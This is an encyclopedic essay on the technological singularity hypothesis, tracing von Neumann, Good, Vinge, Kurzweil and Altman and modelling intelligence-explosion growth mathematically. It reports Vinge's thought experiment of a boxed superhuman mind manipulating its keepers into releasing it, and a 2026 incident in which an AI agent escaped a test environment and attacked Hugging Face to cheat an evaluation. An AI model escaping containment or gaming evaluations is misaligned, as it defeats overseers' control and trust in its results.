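# The Technological Singularity Hypothesis and the Limits of Predicting History after Superhuman Intelligence

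## Where the singularity hypothesis came from and what it claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in the future at which technology produces superhuman intelligence, or superintelligence, meaning a mind or system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that this will happen and that people cannot foresee human affairs beyond that point. The name comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a function or theory stops giving a usable answer, as 1/x does when x reaches zero.

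The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the hypothesis its familiar form between 1982 and 1993. He drew on a remark from a conversation with John von Neumann and a paper by the statistician I. J. Good, each of which made a somewhat different claim from his.

### Von Neumann's remark

John von Neumann, a mathematician who did founding work in game theory and computing, died in 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), which recalled a conversation about how fast technology was advancing and how human life was changing with it. The pace gave the impression that history was nearing "some essential singularity", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

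That one sentence is Ulam's whole report, and it is thin evidence for a worked-out view. He did not date the conversation, explain the phrase or say which of the words were von Neumann's. Letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) include a first draft of the memoir, which Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer at the end of December 1957 with a warning that it was "written in haste". The draft already contains the sentence in its final wording.

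Just before this sentence, Ulam quoted von Neumann's worry that people might lose their curiosity about science and turn to "entirely different things". Ulam did not mention thinking machines in the passage. In the sentence itself, he described a way of life coming to an end, but did not address whether anyone could predict what would follow.

Von Neumann went on making forecasts. Ulam wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his expectations by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical technique of extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Ulam called most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but he was wrong. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too rational a view of historical events, perhaps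 because of game theory.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Others were already writing about machines that might overtake their makers. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. He also dates the first version of Good's argument to 1959.

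The version that people cite came later, in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument rests almost entirely on this definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than the people who designed it, and could therefore design a machine better than itself. The new machine could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument does not determine how large each gain is or how long each round takes, and the speed of the explosion depends on both.

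Good also had to explain why anyone would build the first ultraintelligent machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price. His step from human-level intelligence to far beyond it rests on this guess.

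He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". To value the machine, he borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He thought the machine might be worth a million times that, a "megakeynes", but that "the sign is uncertain" because it could either give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or make humanity redundant.

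Good was willing to describe the first machine but not the later ones, which people would not design, a distinction that later writers often miss. He wrote that the first machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network, run an enormous number of operations in parallel, handle ordinary language well and learn through positive and negative reinforcement, which is a fair sketch of the AI systems of 2026. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century. He declined to speculate about the machines after that, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", and expected society to change "in an unimaginable way".

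### Vinge's singularity

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he dated his first use of the phrase "technological singularity" to a scientific panel in 1982. He reasoned that once a machine matched human intelligence, "the creative impetus would not be from us", and what followed would be "in some sense unknowable".

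Vinge put the idea into print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he predicted that people would before long build minds more intelligent than themselves. History would then pass through a change that nobody could see past, which he compared to the "knotted space-time" at a black hole's centre. The equations of general relativity break down there and give infinite values. By analogy, the models that people use to think about the future would break down at the transition.

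Vinge also wrote science fiction, and he drew the column's evidence from that field. He said that some science-fiction writers already felt they could not extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. According to him, an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between, to delay progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Ten years later he made the full case at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed four ways in which this might happen:

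- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between person and computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge saw several routes to superhuman intelligence, which made him more confident that one would succeed. He grouped computer networks and human-computer interfaces under the name intelligence amplification. He thought this was probably easier than pure AI because it would build on the human brain, where evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

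The claim that humans cannot foresee the future after superhuman intelligence applies to everyone if the superhuman mind is a computer, but only to unamplified people if it is an amplified human. Vinge had hoped that amplification would be the safer route, but he ended up unsure, partly because it could create "a rather sinister elite".

His dates rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which the first three routes depend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that for thirty years AI enthusiasts had been promising results within the next thirty. Vinge therefore gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years from now.

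#### The rise of humankind

Vinge used an analogy with evolution to argue how large the change would be. Animals adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, because they have to try things out in the world. Humans can imagine what would happen and discard the bad ideas, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such simulations at much higher speed would leave humans in much the same position as other animals. He therefore thought Good had missed the worst consequence, which was that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are "the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

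He wrote that he had only analogies to offer for what the world would be like a month or two, or a day or two, after the event, and he again named the rise of humankind. The analogy illustrates a gap between minds well, but it is weaker as evidence about the future. It is a single case, and the animals in it made no forecasts, whereas humans have a theory of what is coming, however poor it may be.

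#### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge drew the essay's most useful distinction while discussing whether a superhuman machine could be locked away. He asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, he argued, the captive would surely find some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. He called a human-like mind that runs faster "weakly superhuman". At a million to one, such a mind could do a thousand years of thinking in a little under nine hours on the masters' clock.

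A strongly superhuman mind is qualitatively better than a human one. Vinge admitted that it is hard to say what such a mind would be like, but he illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed. He asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He clearly expected the answer to be no, although he allowed that the result might be different if someone first cleverly rewired the dog's mind.

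Forecasters lack the time to work out what a weakly superhuman mind would conclude, though people could in principle reach the same conclusions if they had centuries. With a strongly superhuman mind, extra time might not help at all. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence was only about the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

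#### The opaque wall

By 1993 the complaint about science fiction had become common among writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do. Vinge reported that they felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their most extravagant futures millions of years away, but now careful extrapolation led to the unknowable within a short time. Even an interplanetary empire seemed to belong to superhuman minds.

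This is interesting as testimony about what a group of imaginative people found hard to write. But their difficulty does not show whether such a future is impossible to predict or merely makes a bad novel, since a forecast, unlike a novel, does not need characters whom readers can follow.

#### How Vinge differed from von Neumann

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence as a precursor but thought von Neumann had ordinary technological progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, without which there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He repeated the point in the 2001 interview in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, where he also credited von Neumann with the view that advanced technology would make the situation unknowable. That attribution goes beyond what Ulam wrote.

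Vinge also quoted Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine at length. Oddly, he stopped just before the part of Good's paper closest to his own conclusion, the sentence in which Good called the coming change to society unimaginable.

### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the hypothesis runs as follows, with the fourth premise also serving as the conclusion:

1. Technology will produce superhuman intelligence.
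2. That intelligence will then drive progress, and progress will go faster.
3. Humans cannot foresee what it will do or make.
4. So nobody can forecast human affairs after it arrives.

Vinge supported premise 1 with the hardware trend and with an argument from competition. He wrote that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country which forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. He also described what would happen if the premise were false. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against machine minds, and some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. If any of them were right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate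 the design work it required, and the world would have some very powerful machines that never "woke up".

Premise 2 claims both that progress would speed up and that humans would no longer be its creative force. The speed would make the change sudden, but Vinge called the future unknowable in 2001 because of the second claim, which would hold even if progress kept its present pace. Good's argument partly supports both claims, since it shows why machines would take over the designing and why the designs might keep improving, but it does not establish how fast they would improve.

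Vinge's wording shifts most on premise 3. In 1993 he described the singularity as a point at which "our models must be discarded". In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 interview in Wired, he called his view "very narrow" and the time after the singularity "completely unknowable". By 2001 he was calling it unknowable "in some sense", and he softened the word further in later years. Even in the 1993 essay, he did not discard every model. He predicted that the later world would involve networks of extremely high bandwidth and that strongly superhuman minds would copy and merge parts of themselves. He also thought that some notions of ethics would still apply.

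The step to premise 4 also assumes that what the superhuman intelligence does will settle every question a forecaster might ask about human affairs. None of these texts states this assumption. If some questions have the same answer whatever the intelligence does, premises 1 to 3 could all be true and the conclusion would still be too strong.

As of December 2026, parts of the argument can be tested. AI systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. On premise 1, this means they surpass the best humans at some intellectual work, but not yet at nearly all of it. Premise 2 is partly testable because AI now helps to build AI, so researchers can measure whether progress speeds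 up as a result. Premise 3 can be tested on a small scale in fields where machines already outperform specialists, by comparing what the specialists expected with what the machines produced. Premise 4 cannot be tested directly until superhuman intelligence in the full sense exists.

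## Three claims that share the name

Vinge's argument joins several claims, and later writers often kept one of them, dropped the rest and went on calling it the singularity. Three versions are common enough to need separate names:

- Accelerating change is the claim that technological progress speeds up along a regular curve, which forecasters can extend to work out when particular technologies will arrive.
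- The intelligence explosion is Good's claim about machines that design better machines.
- Unpredictability is Vinge's conclusion that nobody can foresee what follows.

Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. For example, the fall in chip prices is relevant to whether change is accelerating, but it cannot show whether anyone could predict life among superhuman minds.

### How writers separated the meanings

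In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, because he thought most conversations about it ranged too widely to examine any one point. As Hanson records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, 13 people sent comments, Vinge replied, and a two-week open debate followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

In his comment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three meanings of "singularity". He used "Verticality" for a time when technology develops extremely fast, "Superintelligence" for the creation of superhuman AI, and "Unpredictability" for a point beyond which people can predict almost nothing. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which belonged to the definition. He asked whether a singularity would have happened if progress became extremely fast and superhuman machines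 arrived, but people had foreseen the result. He regretted that some people had built unpredictability into the definition, because he thought people could predict much about the later world.

Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, drew up a different list at about the same time, which the writer Damien Broderick described in Hanson's discussion. In Sandberg's "Transcension", people turn into something more than human. His "Inflexion Point" is the moment of fastest progress on an S-shaped curve, after which progress slows. His "Prediction Horizon", or "Wall", is the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what happens. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of the three ideas because something so overwhelming tends to end inquiry, as an appeal to the will of God does. He admitted in *The Singularity*, part of the Transhuman Page on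 his website, that the term had "no clear definition".

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known division nine years later in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), where he complained that people had mashed separate ideas into "Singularity paste". The three lists line up roughly as follows.

| Claim | Bostrom, 1998 | Sandberg, about 1998 | Yudkowsky, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Verticality | Inflexion Point | Accelerating Change |
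| Intelligence explosion | Superintelligence | Transcension | Intelligence Explosion |
| Unpredictability | Unpredictability | Prediction Horizon | Event Horizon |

Only the bottom row is a close match. Verticality describes how fast progress is at a particular time, without requiring a regular curve, and the Inflexion Point adds that progress will slow down afterwards. Bostrom's Superintelligence is a single event with no feedback loop. People could reach the Transcension by altering themselves. Yudkowsky rejected the Inflexion Point altogether because he considered it a definition without an argument.

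He also gave each school a modest "core claim" and a "strong claim":

- For Accelerating Change, the core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change follows curves smooth enough to date the arrival of AI.
- For the Event Horizon, the core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that the future is then absolutely unpredictable.
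- For the Intelligence Explosion, the core claim is that smarter minds can make still smarter minds. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

According to Yudkowsky, the core claims support each other but the strong claims tend to conflict. He gave the example of someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, beyond the arrival of superhuman AI. That person assumes that people can foresee what superhuman minds will achieve, which contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace after machines take over the design work, which contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim.

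The claims don't conflict if they apply to different periods. Vinge used the hardware trend only to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive, and expected a runaway process and an unknowable future after that. He could therefore hold versions of all three claims without contradicting himself, unlike a forecaster who extends the same trend past the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature, several of them in Vinge's 1993 essay. They include a shift to new forms of social organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which few if any writers think plausible. He still found that most uses fell into the same three groups, and credited Bostrom and Yudkowsky with the division. Forethought's *Three Types of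 Intelligence Explosion* has since divided the intelligence explosion by what AI must improve to sustain it, which may be software alone, software and chip technology, or both of these and chip production.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil is the leading advocate of accelerating change. He bases his argument on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, set out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). He argues that an evolutionary process uses the methods it developed at one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually runs out of potential, but a new method then replaces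 it and growth continues. Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution and applies the law to both.

His best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale. Steady exponential growth would have made a straight line, but his line curved upwards. Speed for a given cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The machines used five successive technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and Moore's law describes only the fifth. He expected that law to expire by 2019 and another technology to take over.

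Kurzweil then claimed, much more broadly, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Steady doubling every ten years gives about 14,800 years, and his higher figure fits his view that the doubling is speeding up.

The evidence for this larger claim is weaker. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) took fifteen lists of major events in the history of life and technology and plotted the time between successive events. The gaps shrink steadily towards the present, and Kurzweil argued that the trend does not depend on his choice of events, because different lists show it. But the lists were all made at roughly the same date, and people tend to record recent history in finer detail. Fifteen lists that share this bias would show the same trend. There is also no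 unit that measures both the wheel and the World Wide Web, whereas computing has a natural one, calculations per dollar.

According to quotations in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil expects AI to be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and expects people to merge with the AI they have created and "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by 2045. He calls this merger the Singularity. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates.

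Kurzweil's date of 2045 is determined by a threshold he chose, the billionfold increase, rather than by the shape of the curve, and a different threshold would give a different date. He wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. But the apparent position of a knee depends on the scale of the graph, and redrawing the axes can move it by decades. He also accepted that growth rates would stay finite and that there would be no mathematical break.

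#### Why Kurzweil cannot also accept unpredictability

Journalists often credit Kurzweil with Vinge's claim as well as his own. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, wrote that in Kurzweil's version technological progress becomes "impossible to predict". But Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that he believed humans have "sufficient powers of abstraction to make meaningful statements" about life after the Singularity, although some people held that nobody could look past its event horizon. He said he had found it difficult to see that far when he wrote his first book in the 1980s, but twenty years of thinking about it had changed his mind.

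Kurzweil went on to make many such statements. In the 2001 essay, he predicted that most human experience would move into virtual reality. He thought nonbiological intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by the end of the century, and would use only a trivial part of that power to satisfy the wishes of people who had stayed biological. His 2005 book forecasts changes to digestion, warfare, work and play, and ends with intelligence spreading through the universe.

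If the unpredictability claim were true, none of these forecasts would deserve more confidence than its opposite. Nobody could say whether the superhuman minds would look after biological humans or ignore them. Kurzweil would have to give up either the claim or his forecasts, and he has consistently kept the forecasts.

Kurzweil does say that progress will "rupture our ability to follow it", but this is a claim about keeping up, which is weaker than a claim that the future can't be predicted. A passenger on a fast train may be unable to read the station names and still know where the train is going. Kurzweil adds that people will become much smarter as they merge with their technology, and so will eventually be able to keep up. That might help people in 2045, but it couldn't help a forecaster in 2005, who had only ordinary human intelligence.

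### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the word a milder meaning in June 2025. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*. He thought humanity was close to building superintelligence, but that the experience so far was much less strange than one might expect. He wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". For example, people who are amazed when AI writes a beautiful paragraph soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel.

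Altman mainly argues for accelerating change. He described progress as one smooth exponential curve, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Any exponential curve looks this way from every point on it, which explains how very fast change could feel gradual to the people living through it. This also removes the reason to expect a single dramatic date, so Altman wrote that the singularity happens "bit by bit".

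Altman's essay also contains a mild version of the intelligence explosion. Scientists were already using AI to speed up AI research. Altman called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" but noted that it differs from an AI rewriting its own code with no human involved. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) took his "event horizon" to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

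Altman treated some parts of the future as more predictable than others. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He also expected whole classes of jobs to disappear. But he found it hard even to imagine what scientists would have discovered by 2035. This position is more useful than claiming that everything or nothing is foreseeable, although he gave little argument for where he drew the line.

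A singularity can be "gentle", in the sense of feeling gradual, and still end badly, because people can get used to things that are unsafe. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default outcome was clearly not fine. Altman did warn that developers still had to solve the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what people really want over the long term.

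Vinge had already allowed for a gradual version. Vinge's (2005) *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* contrasted a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning, with a "soft takeoff" lasting years. He was hopeful about the soft kind but found it very difficult to be optimistic about the hard kind. He added that people might disagree about when a soft takeoff began and ended.

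In July 2026 Altman told an interviewer that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk posted much the same on X. An AI agent running on two OpenAI models had just broken out of a closed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, replied that the singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and that the agent had only been trying to complete a task humans had set.

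The incident is important evidence about control, but it does not settle any of the three claims. Testing for accelerating change requires measuring the rate of progress over time, and testing for an intelligence explosion requires measuring how much AI speeds up the building of better AI. Testing for unpredictability requires checking whether forecasts get worse as AI gets smarter. Jackson's criterion, an AI that has its own goals and can survive without people, is a fourth meaning of "singularity".

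### How each claim could be true without the others

Three invented cases show that the claims are logically independent.

#### Acceleration without superhuman minds

Kurzweil's curve could hold without an intelligence explosion, and the main trends could be highly predictable. Suppose that nobody ever builds a machine that can outthink its designers, but human researchers use each generation of instruments to build a better one, and the cost of batteries, gene sequencing and computing halves every ten years for two centuries. By the end, each would cost about a millionth of what it did at the start, and forecasters could use the curve to predict when each product would become affordable.

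#### A superhuman mind without runaway growth

Suppose instead that the best humans score 100 on some scale of ability. Machines start at 10 and gain 3 points a year, because design problems get harder as fast as the designers get better. The machines pass the best humans after thirty years and reach 190 after sixty, without ever speeding up. Sandberg described a model of this kind, which he called a "linear takeover" and based on a sketch by Yudkowsky. People notice small differences in ability near their own level much more than differences far below it, so the machines would seem to make no progress for decades and then suddenly overtake humans.

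The future might still be unpredictable in this world, even with slow progress. The economy could grow at its usual rate while machines far more intelligent than their owners gave advice about law, war or religion that no human could have anticipated.

#### Runaway growth towards a foreseeable end

Finally, suppose engineers build a machine whose only aim is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and each version designs a much better successor with the same aim, leading to runaway improvement. Nobody could guess what the chips in the twentieth version would look like, but anyone who knew the aim could foresee that more and more of the available matter and energy would go into computing pi, and that this would probably be bad for people.

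A defender of unpredictability could answer that, in practice, people would not know the machine's aim or whether it would change. That may well be true, but the future would then be unpredictable because people did not know the aim, not simply because the machine was intelligent or its progress fast. The philosopher David Chalmers could therefore argue in detail for an intelligence explosion without any premise about prediction.

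Accelerating change and the intelligence explosion are the hardest pair to separate, since a runaway process speeds up by definition. But only accelerating change implies that progress follows a regular curve. An explosion might come in jumps with long delays between them, and a forecaster who relied on a steady trend would then get the dates wrong.

### A black hole's centre and its horizon

The black hole metaphor makes the three claims harder to keep apart because it contains two different images. One is the singularity at the centre, which Vinge used in his *Omni* column. The other is the event horizon, a boundary some distance from the centre, from inside which nothing, including light, can escape. Kurzweil pointed out in 2005 that nothing becomes infinite at the horizon, noting that it has a finite size and that the forces are finite anywhere someone could measure them.

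The centre and the horizon of a black hole suggest different kinds of ignorance. General relativity fails at the centre but still works at the horizon, where physicists can calculate what happens to an object that falls through, even though an outside observer will never receive news of it. Nobody receives news from the future either, yet people forecast the next few days quite well, so the horizon is a poor image for unpredictability. Vinge's 1993 remark about discarding our models fits the centre. Altman's "event horizon" makes most sense as a point of no return, which is a claim about whether people can stop the process and has little to do with whether they can foresee it.

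Bostrom preferred to call unpredictability a "horizon", because a horizon depends on where the observer stands. In the mailing-list post *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) replied to someone who had defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom wrote that, on that definition, the singularity would not occur for him if he found a way to make one meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even if computing power exploded and change became immensely fast. He wanted to keep "singularity" for the explosive change. He also hoped that "horizon" would make people less likely to decide that they could know nothing and stop thinking.

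Vinge answered the same suggestion in September 1998, during the debate Hanson organised. He agreed that someone who became more than human would regard the event as a horizon, and that the word usefully implies that change continues. But he thought it made the event sound too much like earlier technological changes, to which flexible human minds had adapted. He expected a difference more like the one between a chimpanzee and a human. He also doubted the word's implication that the traveller who arrives is the same one who set out. A child develops from a four-cell embryo, he pointed out, but it would be odd to describe the child as an embryo that had moved past its horizon.

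According to Sandberg, the mathematical sense of "singularity" has led people to assume that the hypothesis requires some quantity to become infinite, and so to dismiss it as physically impossible. Vinge denied that he meant this. In a 2005 talk, he described a mathematical singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

A much older use of the idea involves no infinity. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote about "singular points", at which a tiny cause decides between very different outcomes. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his examples, which include a rock balanced on a mountainside and a spark that sets fire to a forest. Prediction fails at such a point because the outcome depends on so small a cause, even though the laws of nature are the same on either side of it. This can happen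 without anything more intelligent than the person making the prediction.

Vinge attributed the unpredictability to superhuman intelligence, but by 2005 he said only that what lies beyond the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". People may therefore be able to answer some questions about the later world in advance, which the image of a black hole's infinite centre or opaque horizon would not suggest.

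## When growth becomes a mathematical singularity

Some models of AI improvement contain an infinity, though Vinge denied that anything had to become infinite at his singularity. In these models, a quantity such as computing efficiency passes every finite level before a fixed date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) worked out which assumptions produce one and concluded that it is harder to get than recent models of AI research suggest.

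### Growth that feeds on itself

Let A stand for some measure of an AI system's capability. If AI helps to build better AI, the speed at which A rises depends on how high A already is. Economists usually write this as

dA/dt = kA^r

where dA/dt is the rate at which A is rising at a given moment and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r gives the strength of the feedback. When r is 0, the speed of improvement does not depend on A at all. When r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and when r is 2, doubling A quadruples it. A negative r means that progress slows down as A rises.

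The table gives the results when k = 1 and A starts at 1.

| r | Formula for A | A at t = 0.9 | A at t = 0.99 | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 1.90 | 1.99 | Linear |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.10 | 2.24 | Quadratic |
| 1 | e^t | 2.46 | 2.69 | Exponential |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 10 | 100 | Hyperbolic |

With r = 2, A passes every finite number before t = 1, where the formula gives 1/0. The exponential curve has reached only 2.72 by then, and it remains finite at every later time.

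The difference comes from the doubling times. With r = 2, A takes 0.5 units of time to go from 1 to 2, 0.25 to go from 2 to 4, and 0.125 to go from 4 to 8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a single unit of time. With r = 1, every doubling takes equally long, and with r below 1, each takes longer than the last.

Any value of r above 1 leads to a singularity. Moravec, a roboticist, had been surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) solved the equation for exponents just above 1 and found that the singularity arrives at t = 1/(r − 1), which gives t = 10 for r = 1.1 and t = 100 for r = 1.01.

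The human population followed a hyperbolic growth curve for centuries. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Their best fit corresponds to an r of almost exactly 2 and reaches infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. They named Friday 13 November as the day. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that this was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

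The doubling times had been shrinking. According to *News just in* (Hart, 2026), the world population took more than 300 years to grow from 500 million to 1 billion, which it reached in 1805. It took another 121 years to reach 2 billion and 48 more to reach 4 billion, in 1974.

Von Foerster and colleagues attributed this to communication. Animals that cannot communicate well compete for food, so crowding slows their growth, but people can form coalitions, and a larger coalition may be better at improving living conditions. The economist Michael Kremer later proposed a more specific mechanism, which Sandberg includes in his survey. A larger population contains more inventive people, whose inventions support a still larger population. In Kremer's model the population therefore grows at a rate proportional to its square, as in the r = 2 case. Models of AI research replace the extra people with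 extra AI.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Feedback need not follow a power of A. Ord therefore considered any rule dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) stays positive so that A keeps rising. To find out whether A ever becomes infinite, he added up the time that each small gain takes. A short stretch of road takes its length divided by the car's speed, and in the same way a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

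t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If the total is finite, A has a singularity at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. When f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the total is 1, which agrees with the table. When f(A) is A, the time needed to reach any level is the natural logarithm of that level. Logarithms rise without limit, so the total is infinite.

A case in between is dA/dt = A log A. Its percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so the growth is super-exponential. But the time needed to reach a given level depends on the logarithm of that level's logarithm, which rises very slowly but also without limit, so A never reaches infinity in finite time. If A starts at about 2.7, it reaches 15 at t = 1, about 1,600 at t = 2 and about 530 million at t = 3. By t = 4 it has 24 digits.

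Kurzweil preferred this equation. Ord found a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec in which Kurzweil argued for it because he could not see how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world". Kurzweil also believed that growth of this kind was already visible in the long-run data.

Very little separates the two kinds of growth. Moravec showed that squaring the logarithm in A log A brings the singularity back. Ord suggests that A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because they learn a little from each other. He admits that a small amount of duplicated work would prevent this.

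We also can't distinguish the two by taking measurements over a limited period. Suppose a system's capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Someone who knew only the equation with A^r might conclude that capability was heading for a vertical asymptote, growing without limit as it approached a particular date. But Ord points out that if this pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would be finite on every date. The blow-up condition depends on how f(A) behaves as A goes to infinity, which nobody can measure.

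### Improvement in rounds

A differential equation assumes that every gain immediately starts to produce further gains. But a developer has to design, train and test an AI system before it can help to build the next one, so Ord modelled improvement in rounds.

Suppose A starts at 1 and rises by A² in each round. Its values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and the number of digits roughly doubles each round from then on. If A instead grows continuously at a rate of A², it reaches infinity at t = 1. When A grows in rounds, it always stays finite, because each value is the sum of two finite numbers. If every round takes a year, only finitely many rounds have finished by any given date, so A is still finite on that date.

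The growth can still become infinite if the rounds get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term that biologists use for the interval between parents and children. He proved that A has a singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A add up to infinity.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations can finish by any date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A never rises above a fixed level, even after infinitely many generations. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and together they carry A past every level.

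The generation times must shrink fast enough for their total to be finite, and approaching zero does not guarantee this. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on keep getting shorter, but their total eventually exceeds any number of years. This is because the third and fourth rounds together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight, and each later group twice the size of the one before. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on take only a year in total.

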